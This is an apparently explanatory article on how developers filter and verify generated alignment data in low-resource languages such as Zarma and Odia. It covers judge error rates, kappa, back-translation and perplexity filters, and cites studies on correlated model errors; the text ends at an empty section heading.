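# Checking Generated Alignment Data in Languages That Language Models Handle Poorly

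## What is generated alignment data, and why is it hard to check in some languages?

Alignment data is the text that developers use to train a language model to follow instructions, match people's preferences and behave safely. They use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, mostly from the web. People can write alignment data by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use generated alignment data, which another language model either writes from scratch or translates from a language that already has plenty of it.

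Most generated alignment data takes one of three forms. An instruction-response pair consists of a request, such as "Explain why milk goes sour", and a good answer, here a short, correct explanation. A preference pair consists of one request and two answers, with the better one marked. For example, both answers might explain why milk goes sour, but only the marked one mentions bacteria. A safety example shows the model how to handle a risky request, such as by declining to help someone forge a prescription.

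An English-speaking developer can check one of these examples in English by reading it. If the example is in Zarma, a West African language with more than six million speakers, the developer may have nobody on staff who can read it, and so uses a second model to check it. That model may be little better at Zarma than the one that wrote the example.

### From a prompt to a training set

A model called the generator writes or translates the examples, and a filter removes some of them. The developer then trains the target model on the rest, called the accepted pool. The filter can be a simple rule or a judge, which is a language model that scores, compares or labels text from other models. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes pipelines in which models both propose the data and evaluate it.

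Translating existing data is the quickest way to start. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) builds models for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and for Māori. Most low-resource languages lack enough instruction data of their own, so the team translated pairs from five languages that have more. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) combines translation with writing new data directly in the target language, and covers 13 Indian languages. The team used Llama 3.1 405B to translate English reasoning problems, because they considered arithmetic much the same everywhere. For tasks that depend on local knowledge, they used Qwen3-235B to write questions and answers from Wikipedia pages in the target language.

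Their filter had two rules. A language-identification program had to be at least 75% confident that the text was in the right language, and a cap on repeated words removed text that kept repeating itself. Most subsets lost under 2% of their examples. The rules did catch one real failure. When asked to translate into Assamese, the generator often produced Bengali. But neither rule tests whether an answer is true.

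*InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as a judge to filter generated Zarma data. A common method for English has a model write new instructions in the target language, but no model wrote Zarma well enough for that. Instead, Mistral 7B wrote instructions in French on 20 topics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them into Zarma and wrote the responses. A second Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the 50,000 drafts using 3,000 clean Zarma sentences, 20 grammar rules and some glossaries. It corrected 2,535 drafts, flagged 4,563 more that it could not correct, and passed 42,902. Native speakers read the corrected and flagged drafts, but the drafts it passed, which made up 86% of the dataset, were included without that review.

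### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections in which people have marked the right answers), however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens with two unnamed official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The first has two million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language datasets, while the second has 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

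Joshi and colleagues used those same two measures, catalogue entries for labelled data and Wikipedia pages for unlabelled text, to sort the world's languages into six classes. Researchers still cite this scheme more than any other.

| Class | What the languages have | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no digital text | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
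| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | A great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

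The cutoff for calling a language "low-resource" is a matter of choice, and the choice changes results. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used model judges, counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. By that definition, 19 of the papers covered at least one low-resource language. Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian and Thai, already have substantial support in language models, and excluding them lowers the number to 13.

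The classes can be misleading. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is listed as an example of class 3, but *Lost in Translation* (2023) points out that its Wikipedia is among the largest mainly because a bot translated most of the articles. Page counts can mislead for other languages too, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes replacing them with the amount of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages in the same class can also have little in common. Warlpiri, in Australia, and Numma-guhooni, in Kenya, are both in class 0, but Warlpiri is stable and has some software tools, while Numma-guhooni is endangered and has no sign of digital support. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which makes this comparison, reviewed 150 papers and found no agreed definition of "low-resource".

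Zamir and colleagues note that these classes predate modern language models, and instead sort languages by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. Languages with up to 5 million words are extremely low-resource, those with up to 2 billion are low, those with up to 100 billion are medium, and those with more are high. Icelandic does much better on this measure than Saraiki, even though Icelandic has few speakers and Saraiki has millions. A word count is probably a better guide than a catalogue of datasets to whether a model can write or check a language, since models learn mostly from raw text, but the count also includes bad translations.

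### Why the generator and the judge fail together

Suppose a translation bot wrote much of the online text in some language and put the wrong suffix on a whole group of nouns. A generator trained on that text will produce the wrong suffix, because it is the usual one there. A judge trained on the same text will assign the wrong suffix a high probability, so its training gives it no basis for flagging the error.

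Text in low-resource languages tends to come from a limited set of widely reused sources, as *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) observes in a study of West Frisian. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) reports that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web content in lower-resource languages that have translation systems, and some of it seems to have started as poor English written to earn advertising money. Developers also add machine-translated text themselves. Zamir and colleagues supplemented their Chichewa and Māori pretraining data with text machine-translated from English, which is a sensible response to the shortage but also trains the next model on one translation system's patterns.

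*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. When some of the models judged the others, a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen that answer itself. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from its own provider. More accurate models also made more similar errors. The errors a strong judge makes are therefore more likely to be the generator's errors too, though this doesn't make it worse than a weak judge, because it is wrong less often.

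*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a version of the test with known answers). Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

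Those models are out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compares language-model judges with a different type of commercial scoring model and again finds that they make mistakes in the same places. Some of that overlap may come from unwritten marking conventions or disagreement among human raters, and the data cannot separate these causes from shared training.

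None of these experiments concerns a low-resource language, so applying their results to Zarma is an inference. The argument from scarce text supports it, and so does the shortage of models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that when only a few models cover a language, the set of possible generators and judges is extremely small, and Keita and colleagues did end up with two Gemini models. One reason to doubt the inference is that their judge was given grammar rules and glossaries, which did not have to come from the shared training text. Asking the judge in several languages may also help. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), repeating questions in one language soon stopped producing new correct verdicts, while asking in additional languages kept producing them. This result is an upper bound, because it credits the judge if any one of its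 verdicts is right, and a developer without the answers can't tell which one that is.

### What a filter leaves behind

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Sensitivity is the share of bad examples that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Statisticians often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

Take 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are bad, and a judge with 40% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 80 of the bad drafts and misses 120. It also flags 40 of the 800 good drafts and passes 760. The accepted pool therefore holds 880 drafts, and 120 of them, or 13.6%, are bad. In general, if a share $b$ of the drafts is bad, the sensitivity is $s$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

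$$\text{bad share of the accepted pool} = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Raising the sensitivity to 90% lowers the share of bad examples to 2.6%. Adding a second judge with the same 40% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate may lower it much less, depending on which bad examples that judge misses.

| Filter | Bad drafts left | Good drafts left | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
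| One judge, 40% sensitivity | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| One judge, 90% sensitivity | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Two judges, 40% each, identical errors | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| Two judges, 40% each, independent errors | 72 | 722 | 9.1% |

A second judge that misses the same bad drafts as the first removes no more of them. If it also wrongly rejects different good drafts, it discards 38 more good ones, and the share of bad drafts rises slightly to 14.3%. A second judge whose misses are independent of the first's would catch 40% of the remaining 120 bad drafts. Real pairs of judges presumably fall between these cases, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that many pairs share more of their misses than a developer would hope.

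A high pass rate can mean that the data is good or that the filter misses errors. The weak judge passes 88% of the drafts and the good one passes 78%, so the worse filter makes the data look cleaner. Chitale and colleagues read their drop rates of under 2% as a sign of high quality. They may be right, and they did have native speakers rate a sample, but a filter that rarely rejects even bad data would give the same figure.

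The same problem arises in the Zarma project. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 2,535 drafts, but native speakers judged that 1,978 of them had needed no correction. Reading these flagged drafts gives some idea of the model's false alarms, but it can't show how many faulty drafts the model missed among the 42,902 it passed.

To estimate both rates, people have to label a set of examples that includes some the judge passed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a set to correct a judge's raw pass rate. (In that paper, a "positive" is a correct response, so its "specificity" is what is called sensitivity here.) For example, the weak judge passes 95% of good drafts and 60% of bad ones. If it passes 88% overall, the share of good drafts must be (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or 80%, which matches the share the example started with.

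### Agreement when defects are rare

Many studies report agreement instead of either rate. Agreement is the percentage of items that the judge and a human labeled the same way, and it is not very informative when bad items are rare. If 1 item in 500 is bad, a judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero but still agrees with the humans on 499 of the 500 items, or 99.8%.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

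$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items that the two raters labelled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share they would have matched on by luck alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that never flags, chance agreement is also 99.8%, so kappa is 0. The same thing happened in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where two raters checked 100 rewritten moral dilemmas. On one of the questions, one rater answered "yes" every time and the other did so 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the items but had a kappa of 0.00.

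In 2025, Chitale and colleagues found strong percentage agreement between GPT-4o and native speakers on toxicity and other problematic content. But only 27 of some 10,000 ratings were zero, the lowest mark, and the researchers expected toxic items to be rare or absent because the prompts were harmless. Agreement about harmless text doesn't show that GPT-4o would have detected harmful text.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely even where no label is rare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on English chatbot answers in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Correcting for chance explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues exclude items that humans called a tie from the agreement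 figure but appear to include them in kappa, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

Kappa is also flawed, because it changes with the share of bad items even when the raters are no better or worse. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, nearly all of them fit for breeding, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, with the examiners still agreeing on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. Labels are often skewed like this in safety evaluation, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

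Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't shift with the share of bad items. For example, a judge that catches 4 of the 5 bad items in a set of 500 and wrongly flags 5 of the 495 good ones has a sensitivity of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a kappa of 0.57. If half the items were bad, the same judge's kappa would be 0.79, and the other two figures would be unchanged. But sensitivity can only be measured on bad items. If a sample of 500 contains just one, the measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, and even with 5, a single item changes it by 20 points.

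## What can back-translation and other automatic checks detect?

Most pipelines begin with lightweight programs that each test one surface property of the text, such as its language. If the data is a translation, the developer can also test its meaning without a speaker of the language, by having a model translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Researchers call this back-translation, or round-trip translation, and have argued about its value for decades. It finds many gross errors, but it can miss a changed "not" or "must", which may be the most important word in a safety example.

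### Language, repetition and perplexity filters

A language-identification program estimates the probability that a text is in each of the languages it covers. Chitale and colleagues used one on UPDESH, where it caught Bengali that the generator had written instead of Assamese in a translation task. The filters removed 17% of that task's examples. Bengali and Assamese share a script, so a filter that checked only the script would have missed this error. The program needs enough training text in both languages to tell them apart, and a low-resource language may not have enough. Text that mixes the two is even harder to detect, because the program classifies the text as a whole.

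A repetition filter measures how much of a text consists of words or phrases that have already appeared, and rejects the text if that share exceeds a limit. It catches output from a generator stuck in a loop, as happened with some of UPDESH's reasoning examples in Urdu, but misses any mistake that the generator makes only once.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, usually a small one. If the model predicts each word from the four before it, the perplexity of a text of $N$ words is

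$$\text{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_{i-4},\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is high for scrambled or badly ungrammatical text, but low for fluent falsehoods and for grammatical errors that are common in the model's training text.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, used a filter of this kind on 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic pretraining text in ten Indian languages. They trained a five-word model on 14.5 million samples from Wikipedia and other collections, and by default set each language's cutoff so that 80% of a held-out validation set would pass. Some of the training samples were synthetic, which makes the filter more likely to accept patterns typical of generated text. All their filters together discarded only 1.45% to 4.80% of the new text, depending on how they produced it. If they kept the default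 cutoff, the new text passed far more often than the validation text, perhaps only because it was more predictable.

Manoj and colleagues also trained a small classifier to sort texts into high and low quality. It was 98.9% accurate, but its training labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the test labels apparently did too. If so, the figure measures how well the classifier reproduces Gemini's labels, and native speakers might not agree with either model's labels.

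### Quality-estimation scores

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a human translation. The best-known programs belong to the COMET family. They use an encoder, a network that turns sentences in many languages into comparable lists of numbers, and are trained on human ratings of earlier translations to predict how people would rate a new one. The reliability of a COMET score is therefore limited by how well the encoder represents the language and by the quality of the ratings. AfriCOMET adapts the method to some African languages, but many other languages have nothing similar. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers languages including Dyula, Wolof and Central Aymara, generally avoids COMET because many of its languages lack a reliable scoring model.

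Quality estimation misses errors even in well-supported languages. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested COMET-QE, a 2021 quality-estimation model, on 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had put into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate. The researchers divided COMET-QE's scores into three bands. Discarding the lowest band would have caught only 3 of the 13 inadequate translations (23%) and removed 7% of the adequate ones. Discarding the middle band too would have raised these rates to 69% and 33%. Of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk to a patient, two were in the top band. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately chose many error-prone sentences, but these are the kinds of errors a safety filter has to catch.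 Oksanen's *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reports that Kanojia and colleagues found in 2021 that even a strong quality-estimation model missed errors in which a negation had been removed or a word replaced with its opposite.

A newer approach is to prompt a large language model to compare the translation with its source. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat did this for a pretraining corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens. For 12 of their 22 languages, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it both translated the English documents and scored its own translations from 0 to 100, with 75 as the pass mark. By volume, 93% of the Hindi documents passed the first time, but only 57% of the Kannada ones did. The team also planted errors in some translations and found that the model was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English. They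 acknowledge that it may be biased towards its own translations. For the other ten languages, which include Bodo and Santali, they have not yet established how well the scores agree with native speakers' judgements.

### How a back-translation check works

Let $x$ be an English sentence and $f$ the model that translates it, so that $f(x)$ is the sentence in, say, Odia. A second model $g$ translates it back into English, giving $g(f(x))$. The developer then computes a similarity score

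$$s\bigl(x,\ g(f(x))\bigr)$$

and keeps the example if the score is high enough.

Back-translation is attractive because both of the texts to compare are in English, as *M-GATE* (2026) explains. Scoring the Odia directly would require a judge that knows Odia at least as well as the translator does. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) proposes round trips for testing the models themselves, because translated knowledge tests don't measure how well a model handles a language. Zamir and colleagues used round trips to assess existing translation systems, since writing new test sets for every language would cost too much. They point out that a round trip can start from a well-resourced language closer to the target instead of English.

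The difficulty is that the score depends on two translations, and the developer only wants to know about the first.

| Forward translation | Return translation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | High | Good example kept |
| Wrong | Reproduces the error | Low | Bad example rejected |
| Wrong | Repairs the error | High | Bad example kept |
| Right | Introduces an error | Low | Good example rejected |

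Back-translation misses more errors when the model translating back repairs them, and flags more correct text when that model adds errors of its own. The developer sees only the score, so they can't tell whether it was caused by the model that produced the text or the one that translated it back.

Suppose a machine manual calls for a service "after 30 hours of operation" and the Finnish version has 300. Back-translation should expose this error, because a faithful translation back into English also has 300, and anyone who reads English can see the mismatch.

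Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, shows that translating back can hide an error. The online translator Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, but returned a perfect "tit for tat" because it substituted words one by one and then reversed the substitutions. Somers also shows that a good translation can come back garbled. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but translated that back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", so a filter would discard the Italian sentence because of errors in the returned English.

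A translator can also fail by leaving the sentence in English. The return model then has nothing to translate, so the two texts match exactly. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found this mainly in sentences made up of names and titles, where it isn't always a mistake. A language-identification filter would catch an answer entirely in English, but might pass a long answer with one English sentence.

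More generally, any two programs that undo each other get a perfect score. If $f$ and $g$ both spelled every word backwards, every sentence would return intact, but no speaker of any language could read the text in between. The danger is greatest when developers train a model on the score itself. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* rewards a translator only for its round trips, and warns that the forward text might become nonsense. The forward translations moved closer to human ones in every language tested, so that does not seem to have happened.

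### How well the scores predict quality

Somers found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between the scores of forward translations and those of round trips, using four texts of about 100 sentences each and five online translators. The scores came from BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. In a second experiment, three texts that were easy to translate and three that were hard got roughly the same round-trip scores. Online translators of that time substituted word for word when a sentence was too hard for them, which tends to return the original words even if the result makes no sense in either language. One round trip scored 0.59, which is high, although it began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts".

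BLEU was part of the problem, as Somers suspected. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, give the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which was translated into German and back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning is intact, but BLEU ranked the sentence 1,947th out of 1,997. A measure of semantic similarity, which compares an encoder's representations of the two sentences rather than their words, ranked it near the middle.

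The researchers then compared both kinds of measure with human ratings of translations from a 2019 competition, using Google Translate to translate back into English. The table gives correlations for translations from English into five of the eight languages, and the average for all eight. System-level figures compare the average scores of whole translation systems, while sentence-level figures compare individual translations.

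| English into | System level, word overlap | System level, semantic | Sentence level, word overlap | Sentence level, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Gujarati | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Kazakh | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian | −0.33 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Chinese | −0.60 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average of eight | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

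Semantic similarity does much better at both levels, but the sentence-level figures are the relevant ones here because filtering is done one example at a time. They measure how often the score ranks two translations in the same order as human raters do. A value of 0.27 means that the rankings agree about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough to choose between two generators, because errors average out over thousands of sentences, but it is a poor basis for keeping or discarding a single answer.

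Gujarati and Kazakh, the languages in the table with the least data, have good results at the sentence level. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because the competing systems for these languages differed widely in quality, and it is easy to tell a terrible translation from a decent one. When they compared only the best systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2019, so a developer today is more likely to be looking for small errors in fairly good text, where the good results may not hold.

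For English into German, Crone and colleagues found even weaker sentence-level correlations with human ratings: 0.08 for a measure of character overlap and 0.07 for their first semantic measure. Unreliable human ratings may partly explain this. The German translation of a sentence about religious beliefs before 1890 was little more than a deity's name repeated three times, but human raters gave it an average score of 87 out of 100.

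Semantic similarity measures can also miss errors that reverse a sentence's meaning, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences. Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SemMT*, found that a widely used encoder rated two sentences as 93% similar although one had "at least" where the other had "at most". On a medicine label, that error could turn a minimum dose into a maximum. About 17% of the 3.8 million sentences they examined, mostly from news, the web and parliamentary debates, contained a quantity or a logical relation of this kind. They converted these parts of each sentence into formal patterns and compared the patterns. This method found 213 errors in Google Translate, compared with 173 for other similarity measures.

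### When the return trip repairs the error

Planting errors shows how many a check misses, which correlations don't, because the researcher knows where all the errors are. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors, one per passage, in published translations of two farm-machinery manuals across 24 European languages. Some changed a number or a unit, and others replaced a word with its opposite, weakened "must" to "should", or removed a negation or a condition. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model, then translated the passages back into English, and a set of rules checked whether each error was still visible. Excluding removed conditions, which the rules measured unreliably, 87% of the errors were still visible. The rules also flagged 24% of the unaltered passages.

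Oksanen then trained the same model on ten other manuals from the manufacturer, as a company might do to get better translations. The model improved on the usual measures, with its COMET score rising from 80.0 to 84.9 and its character overlap with the English manuals rising from 51 to 71. But only 67% of the planted errors were visible in its translations, and for weakened obligations the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one passage, the English read "Used oil must be collected and disposed of", and the planted Estonian version had "should" in place of "must". The trained model translated the Estonian as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company". It had learned that English manuals use "must", and it used that word regardless of the Estonian.

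If these rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 200 of them bad, the untrained model would accept 634 drafts, 26 of them bad (4.1%), and discard 192 good ones. The trained model would accept 730, 66 of them bad (9.0%). Real errors are more varied than planted ones, so the true figures would differ, but the trained model would still be the worse check despite its higher translation scores.

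The same thing could happen with alignment data, because a large language model is strongly biased toward sensible answers. If a translator drops the "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia", the return model may well put it back, because the warning appears many times in its training data. The two answers in a preference pair can also differ in a single detail. If the forward translation loses that detail and the return translation restores it, the check passes a pair in which neither answer is better.

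Oksanen also had the model compare the English with the translation and report any difference. Before training, it found 22% of the planted errors (again leaving out conditions). After training on other planted errors, it found 90%. But Oksanen, who reads Finnish, checked the trained model's 20 alerts on unaltered Finnish passages from one manual and found that 19 were false. A simple rule that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught every planted number and unit error. It also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different thousands separator, but hardly any of the unaltered text. Such a rule is very easy to add, and it can't repair an error because it doesn't translate.

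### When a person reads the back-translation

An English-speaking developer can also read the back-translation instead of scoring it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write requests for web forms, such as a hotel booking, using machine translation into Czech or Estonian. Some saw a back-translation, some saw highlighting on words that a quality-estimation program flagged as likely mistranslated, and some saw suggested paraphrases or a combination of these. Compared with highlighting alone, back-translation alone raised users' confidence much more than it raised translation quality. Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 with back-translation and 2.84 with highlighting, while native speakers rated the translations 4.24 and 4.13.

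Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each of 28 translated discharge sentences to a patient. One group saw a quality estimate from COMET-QE, and the other saw a back-translation from Google Translate. The COMET-QE group made better decisions overall when answers were weighted by the physicians' confidence, but the back-translation group was better at spotting the most dangerous errors. This makes sense because a physician can recognize a wrong drug instruction in English, while a general quality score doesn't show what the error is or how much harm it could do.

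In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), English speakers decided whether translations into Spanish were good enough to share. Oksanen reports that back-translation improved their decisions more than any other kind of help, and led to less misplaced trust than a language model's explanations did. Zouhar and colleagues measured whether people could produce a better translation, while the other two studies measured whether people could recognise a bad one, which is closer to a developer's task. However, all three studies used languages that machine translation handles fairly well. Readers also can't see errors that the model corrects when it translates the text back.

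### The back-translation check in UPDESH

UPDESH shows how developers use the check in practice. For the translated half of the dataset, Chitale and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each of eight subsets in each of 13 languages, about 426,000 in all. Llama 3.1 405B had translated them from English. Llama 3.3 70B translated them back, and the team compared the result with the original using chrF, a measure of character overlap. If $P$ is the share of short character sequences in the returned text that also occur in the original, and $R$ is the share of those in the original that also occur in the returned text, then

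$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $\beta$, usually 2, sets how much more $R$ counts than $P$. Identical texts score 100.

| Language | Few-shot reasoning | Maths | Reading comprehension | Average of eight subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 82.1 | 79.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 |
| Hindi | 87.1 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Assamese | 96.6 | 79.9 | 65.1 | 75.5 |
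| Odia | 93.6 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 58.3 |

The team described the scores as consistently high and took them to confirm "robust translation quality". That is generous for Odia, where a score of 43 for reading comprehension could mean bad Odia, a return model that translates Odia badly, or a good paraphrase that uses different words. chrF can't separate these. It is also poor at detecting small but serious errors. Changing "must" to "should" in the sentence about used oil leaves seven of its eight words unchanged, so it lowers the score less than a harmless rewording of the last few words.

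Some of the highest scores are puzzling too. Assamese and Odia have the least data of the four languages, yet they have the best results on few-shot reasoning, where each example includes several worked problems. A score of 97 means that the back-translation matches the original almost letter for letter, which is unusual for a long passage that has really been translated into another language and back. The translator may have left much of the text in English. The published figures may also contain mistakes, since three pairs of neighbouring languages have identical scores on one subset, to two decimal places.

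Chitale and colleagues chose the smaller Llama model for back-translation partly because it was faster and partly because they expected it to give a conservative estimate. They reasoned that a weaker translator adds errors of its own, so the true quality must be at least as high as the score. But if the model also repairs errors as it translates back, the score can be too high.

Repairs are more likely when both models come from one family. Meta made both Llamas, and they probably learned Odia from much of the same text. If that text regularly uses the wrong word for a mathematical term, the first model will write the wrong word and the second will translate it as if it were the right one. The English then comes back correct, but the Odia would still confuse a student who speaks the language. A high score from such a pair does rule out gibberish and the loss of whole paragraphs, because the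 second model could not have rebuilt the English from a translation with those faults. But the score is weak evidence that the Odia is natural or uses the terms a native speaker would.

Changing the return model helps somewhat. Moon and colleagues tried eight return models on translations from English into German, and the semantic measures gave similar results with all but the weakest. The most accurate return model was not always the best for this check. They suspected that some models turned faulty output back into the original, for example by expanding "Kim" to "Kim Jong Un" when the forward translation had dropped the rest of the name. A developer can also put a few hundred good human translations through the same return model. If those also score about 58 in Odia, the low scores probably come from the back-translation. If they score 80, the generator is the more likely cause.

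### Text that has no original

The other half of UPDESH, about 2.2 million examples, has no English original to compare a back-translation with, because a model wrote nearly all of it directly in each language.

A developer could instead start the round trip in Odia, translating an answer into English and back. This tests the two translators, not the answer. If the answer gives the wrong date for a festival, two faithful translations will preserve the error and the round trip will score well. The developer also needs a similarity measure that works in Odia, because both texts being compared are in Odia. Moon and colleagues could not use one of their two semantic measures on round trips that began in Gujarati or Kazakh, because the encoder did not cover those languages. Crone and colleagues left out Nepali and Sinhala for a similar reason.

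Many datasets combine translated text and text generated directly in the target language within a single example. In the Zarma project of Keita and colleagues, back-translation could check the instructions against the French originals but could not check the responses, which the target model learns to imitate, because Gemini wrote them directly in Zarma.

Even when there is an original to compare against, the check only tests whether the two versions agree. Oksanen points out that an unsafe instruction passes if the translation is faithful. Translating a Zarma response into French would at least give a French speaker, or a judge, a rough idea of its content, but they would still have to work out whether it was true.

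## How closely do model judges agree with native speakers?

Unlike back-translation, a model judge can read and score an answer written directly in Zarma or Odia. The score is useful only if it resembles the one a native speaker would give. Researchers compare judges on three easily confused properties. Consistency means giving the same verdict when the same answer appears in different languages. Correlation means ranking answers in the same order as native speakers. Leniency means tending to give higher scores than native speakers do.

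Suppose native speakers and two judges rate four Odia answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Speakers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Judge A is one point too lenient but has the order exactly right. Judge B has the right average and a useless order. The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between an answer's rank in the judge's list and its rank in the speakers' list, and there are $n$ answers without ties, then

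$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Judge A's correlation is 1 and Judge B's is 0.

Both faults cause errors when a filter keeps only answers that score 4 or more. The speakers would keep only the fourth answer, Judge A would keep the third as well, and Judge B would keep the third and discard the fourth. But Judge A's leniency does no harm if the developer only needs to know which of two answers is better, as in a preference pair. Judge A ranks all six possible pairs correctly, while Judge B ranks only three correctly.

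Consistency is easy to test because it can be measured without native speakers. The test can show that a judge is wrong somewhere, but it can't show that the judge is right, since a judge that gives every answer a 5 in every language would pass.

### The same answer in different languages

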